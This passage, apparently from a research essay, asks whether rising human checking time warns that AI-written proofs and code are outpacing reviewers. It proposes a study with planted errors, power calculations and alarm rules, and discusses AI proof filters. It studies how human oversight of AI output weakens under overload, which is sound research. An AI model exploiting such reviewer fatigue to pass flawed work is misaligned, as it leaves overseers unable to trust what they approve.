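| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

From these results, He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They warn that counting undone changes misses many defects. AI reviewers may also have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, so the results do not show that people can review half as carefully without harm.

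Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval, after allowing for their size and author. That looks like the rise in checking time that the proposal predicts, and it came without a visible rise in errors. However, nobody recorded how long the reviewers spent reading. The figure is calendar time, and a reviewer with twice as many changes waiting will take longer to return to each one.

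Open-source projects show a similar shift toward less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading AI projects the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person working with AI went through without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for changes made without AI.

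Review probably becomes less thorough in mathematics too, because referees with too many papers have the same reasons as overloaded code reviewers to look less closely. The reassuring part of the code findings applies less well to mathematics, because faulty code often fails when somebody runs it, so a company may discover a bad change within days, while a false lemma can go unnoticed in a journal for years. If corrections to published proofs stayed flat for ten months, that would be very little evidence of how many errors referees had missed.

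### A study that could settle the question

The existing evidence shows what a direct test needs. In each round, organisers would collect new, unpublished problems so that neither the models nor the readers could look up the answers. The contributors would rate the problems' difficulty beforehand, and the organisers would aim for the same mix of difficulty every time. These ratings are rough, so it would be safer to have an older model attempt the same problems as the newest one. An open-weight model would be a good choice because anyone can keep a copy, whereas companies retire their commercial models. Each problem would also come with a human proof. Readers would not know who or what had written each proof, and rewriting some of the proofs in a common style would help separate the effects of the writing from those of the mathematics.

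The organisers would then plant a single fatal error in some of the proofs, using the same methods each time. They might cite a theorem as slightly stronger than it is, or put a mistake in one line of a long calculation. Because the methods stay fixed, a rise in misses would mean that readers found these kinds of error harder to spot in the new model's writing.

Planted errors can't show whether the model's own errors have become harder to spot, so the study also needs flawed proofs that no person has altered. A few already exist from the Euclid project, where Li and colleagues had experts confirm 26 errors among the 1,395 proofs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. New attempts at all 26 propositions succeeded, so each has both a flawed and a sound AI proof. But an AI judge found the errors first, so the collection leaves out any that were too subtle for the judge to catch.

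Research papers supply harder examples, with errors hidden better than a person inventing them for a test would easily manage. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. In an early version, the researchers' program, OSVerify, found a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed. Liu describes a manuscript on another conjecture in which OSVerify caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify then caught a second error that broke it.

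The same referees should return in every round, but they will get faster with practice. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, two groups of readers were 20% and 23% quicker on the last 70 scans than on the first 55. If referees sped up by 20% between rounds and the new proofs took 25% longer to check, the two changes would cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Referees would also get faster on the human proofs and the older model's proofs, so checking times on those would show the practice effect.

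Readers would be paid by the hour and have no deadline, while software logged their active time. When they stopped, they would say why: they were convinced, had found a fatal error, could not follow the argument, lacked the expertise or no longer thought the effort worthwhile. They would also mark which steps they had checked. In 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten August results, Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed major error that remained unresolved, but the assessments only partly covered some of the results that the proofs depend on.

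Bodkin and colleagues suggest a further test. In their audits of AI-written code, the people responsible have to explain the work without help from AI. Organisers could likewise ask readers who had accepted a proof to explain its hardest step without AI. A reader who can't may have stopped checking because they were tired, even if they gave another reason.

A single round can show that slow checks and missed errors go together, but not which comes first. Even six rounds would include at most a few cases where checking time rose and missed errors then increased, and those could be coincidences. The organisers could learn more from the same data by testing whether the readers whose times rose most in one round tended to miss more errors in the next, because each reader would add evidence.

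Researchers could also test this without waiting for new models, by making four versions of one proof and giving each to different readers. Each version would contain the same kind of error at a different depth, from an obvious place in the main lemma to the middle of a tedious calculation. If readers spend longer on the second version but still find the error, and start to miss it only on the third, the extra checking time was an early warning. If they miss more errors on the second version in the same number of hours, there was no such warning. This would test the idea within months, although it covers only one of the ways proofs get harder.

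### How many checks it would take

The number of checks needed depends on how much checking times vary. Suppose the natural logarithm of checking time has a standard deviation of 0.6 for proofs of similar length and difficulty. If a typical check takes 2.5 hours, about two thirds will take between 1.4 and 4.6 hours. Nobody has published this standard deviation for proofs, so 0.6 is a guess.

The proposal needs to detect a 25% rise, which is 0.223 on the logarithmic scale. The usual standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to want an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The number of independent checks per generation is then

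*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² ÷ 0.223² ≈ 113

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. If the standard deviation were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the study would need about 200 checks.

Pandit and colleagues needed 153 minutes of experts' time per olympiad solution, including the reviews. At that rate, 113 checks would take roughly 290 hours for each generation. Research proofs would take longer, about 565 hours in total if each took five hours.

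"Independent" means that each check has a different reader and a different proof. Few fields have 113 specialists available, so each person would have to read several proofs. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how the organisers assign proofs to readers. Suppose differences between readers account for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.36 (the square of 0.6), and everything else accounts for 0.20.

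| Who reads | Checks needed per generation |
|---|---|
| A different person for every check | 113 |
| The same people for both generations, with equal numbers from each | 63 |
| Different people for each generation, ten proofs per person | about 570 |

The study needs only a handful of readers if the same people read both generations, because differences between readers then cancel out. With separate readers for each generation, it would need 57 per generation, because ten checks by one person mostly repeat the same measurement of that person's speed.

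The figure of 63 is right only if a new model slows every reader by the same proportion. The slowdown probably will vary, since the June referees in First Proof disagreed about whether the same text was hard to check. If it varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the study needs at least seven readers, however many proofs each one checks. Twenty readers who each check five proofs from each generation would be enough, or 100 checks per generation. Giving several readers the same proof adds less information than giving them different proofs, because a badly written proof slows everyone who reads it.

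To detect a rise in the miss rate from 14% to 29%, as in the simple search model, the study would need about 115 flawed proofs per generation. To detect a rise from 14% to 19%, it would need about 860. The best argument for timing checks is that, if checking hours change before the miss rate does, about a hundred timed checks could reveal a problem that would take many hundreds of planted errors to measure directly.

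A full round of 115 flawed proofs and 113 sound ones would take about 580 hours per generation at Pandit's rate. About half of the proofs would be flawed, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common, so the study would probably understate how often referees miss errors in ordinary work. If a more realistic 10% were flawed, the study would need 1,150 proofs to include 115 flawed ones. It would take less time to keep the share at half in every round and look only at changes between rounds.

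### Where to spend scarce hours

Nie and colleagues look at the same shortage from the other side and ask which proofs experts should read at all. They propose that an AI program reject as many invalid proofs as possible, as long as it wrongly rejects no more than a small share of valid ones, such as 5%. People then read only what passes. The number of proofs they have to read for each valid one they receive is

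1 + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *R*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *F*)]

where *p* is the share of valid proofs at the start, *R* is the share of invalid proofs that the program rejects, and *F* is the share of valid proofs that it rejects by mistake.

OSVerify first searches the whole proof, then smaller and smaller pieces, for possible errors. It then checks each suspected error separately to see whether it is real and fatal. On research problems from First Proof, with the model gpt-oss-120b and *F* held to 5%, it rejected 58% of invalid proofs. Taking a vote over 16 judgments of each proof by the same model rejected 36%. If one proof in ten is valid, experts would read about seven proofs per valid one after the vote and about five after OSVerify. Across three test sets, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs that people had to read by 46% on average, and by 57% after further training.

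These savings may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they used to measure the results. The formula also counts proofs rather than hours, and it assumes that the experts correctly judge every proof they receive.

A filter like this would distort the measurements the proposal relies on. Suppose that after the vote, experts read about six invalid proofs for each valid one and miss the flaws in 14% of the invalid ones. OSVerify then removes two of every six invalid proofs, all with flaws the experts would have found anyway. The experts accept as many false proofs as before, but their miss rate rises to 21% because only the harder cases are left. Their average time per invalid proof would probably rise too. A team tracking either number would have to keep the filter unchanged between rounds or send the experts some unfiltered proofs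 in every round.

Experts would also need to check the filter, because if they never see the proofs it rejects, nobody will know whether it is discarding valid ones. They could find out by spending perhaps one hour in ten on a random sample of rejected proofs.

### When to raise the alarm

The organisers should agree on an alarm rule before the first round, so nobody can choose the most reassuring number afterwards. A reasonable rule would compare the newest model with the fixed older one, using the same problems and readers, on three measures: time spent on accepted proofs, the share of known errors readers missed, and the share of checks they abandoned.

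A clear rise in missed errors or a large rise in abandoned checks, for instance from 5% to 15%, should trigger the overload warning regardless of checking time. A change in checking time alone should not trigger it, but if time on accepted proofs rises by 25% or falls by 20% (equal changes on a logarithmic scale), the organisers should double the number of planted errors in the next round and find out what the readers are missing.

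Using three measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each has a 5% chance of one and they are independent, at least one will give a false alarm in 14% of rounds and in 60% of six-round studies. Lowering the chance to 1% for each measure reduces the six-round figure to 17%, but the study then needs about 50% more checks.

Changes in time and accuracy can combine in four ways.

| Checking time | Share of errors found | Most likely meaning | Alarm? |
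|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Readers have become more careful, perhaps because they trust the model less | No |
| Rises | Falls | Errors are better hidden, and the extra effort is not enough | Yes |
| Falls | Rises | Readers have learned where to look, have better tools or are reading clearer proofs | No |
| Falls | Falls | Readers are hurrying, giving up early or trusting the model too much | Yes |

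Checking time would count as an early warning only if the hours rose while accuracy held steady, and accuracy then fell in later rounds. If accuracy fell first, or fell while the hours stayed flat, as happened at Obaro's second hospital, the organisers would do better to stop timing readers and spend the money on more planted errors.
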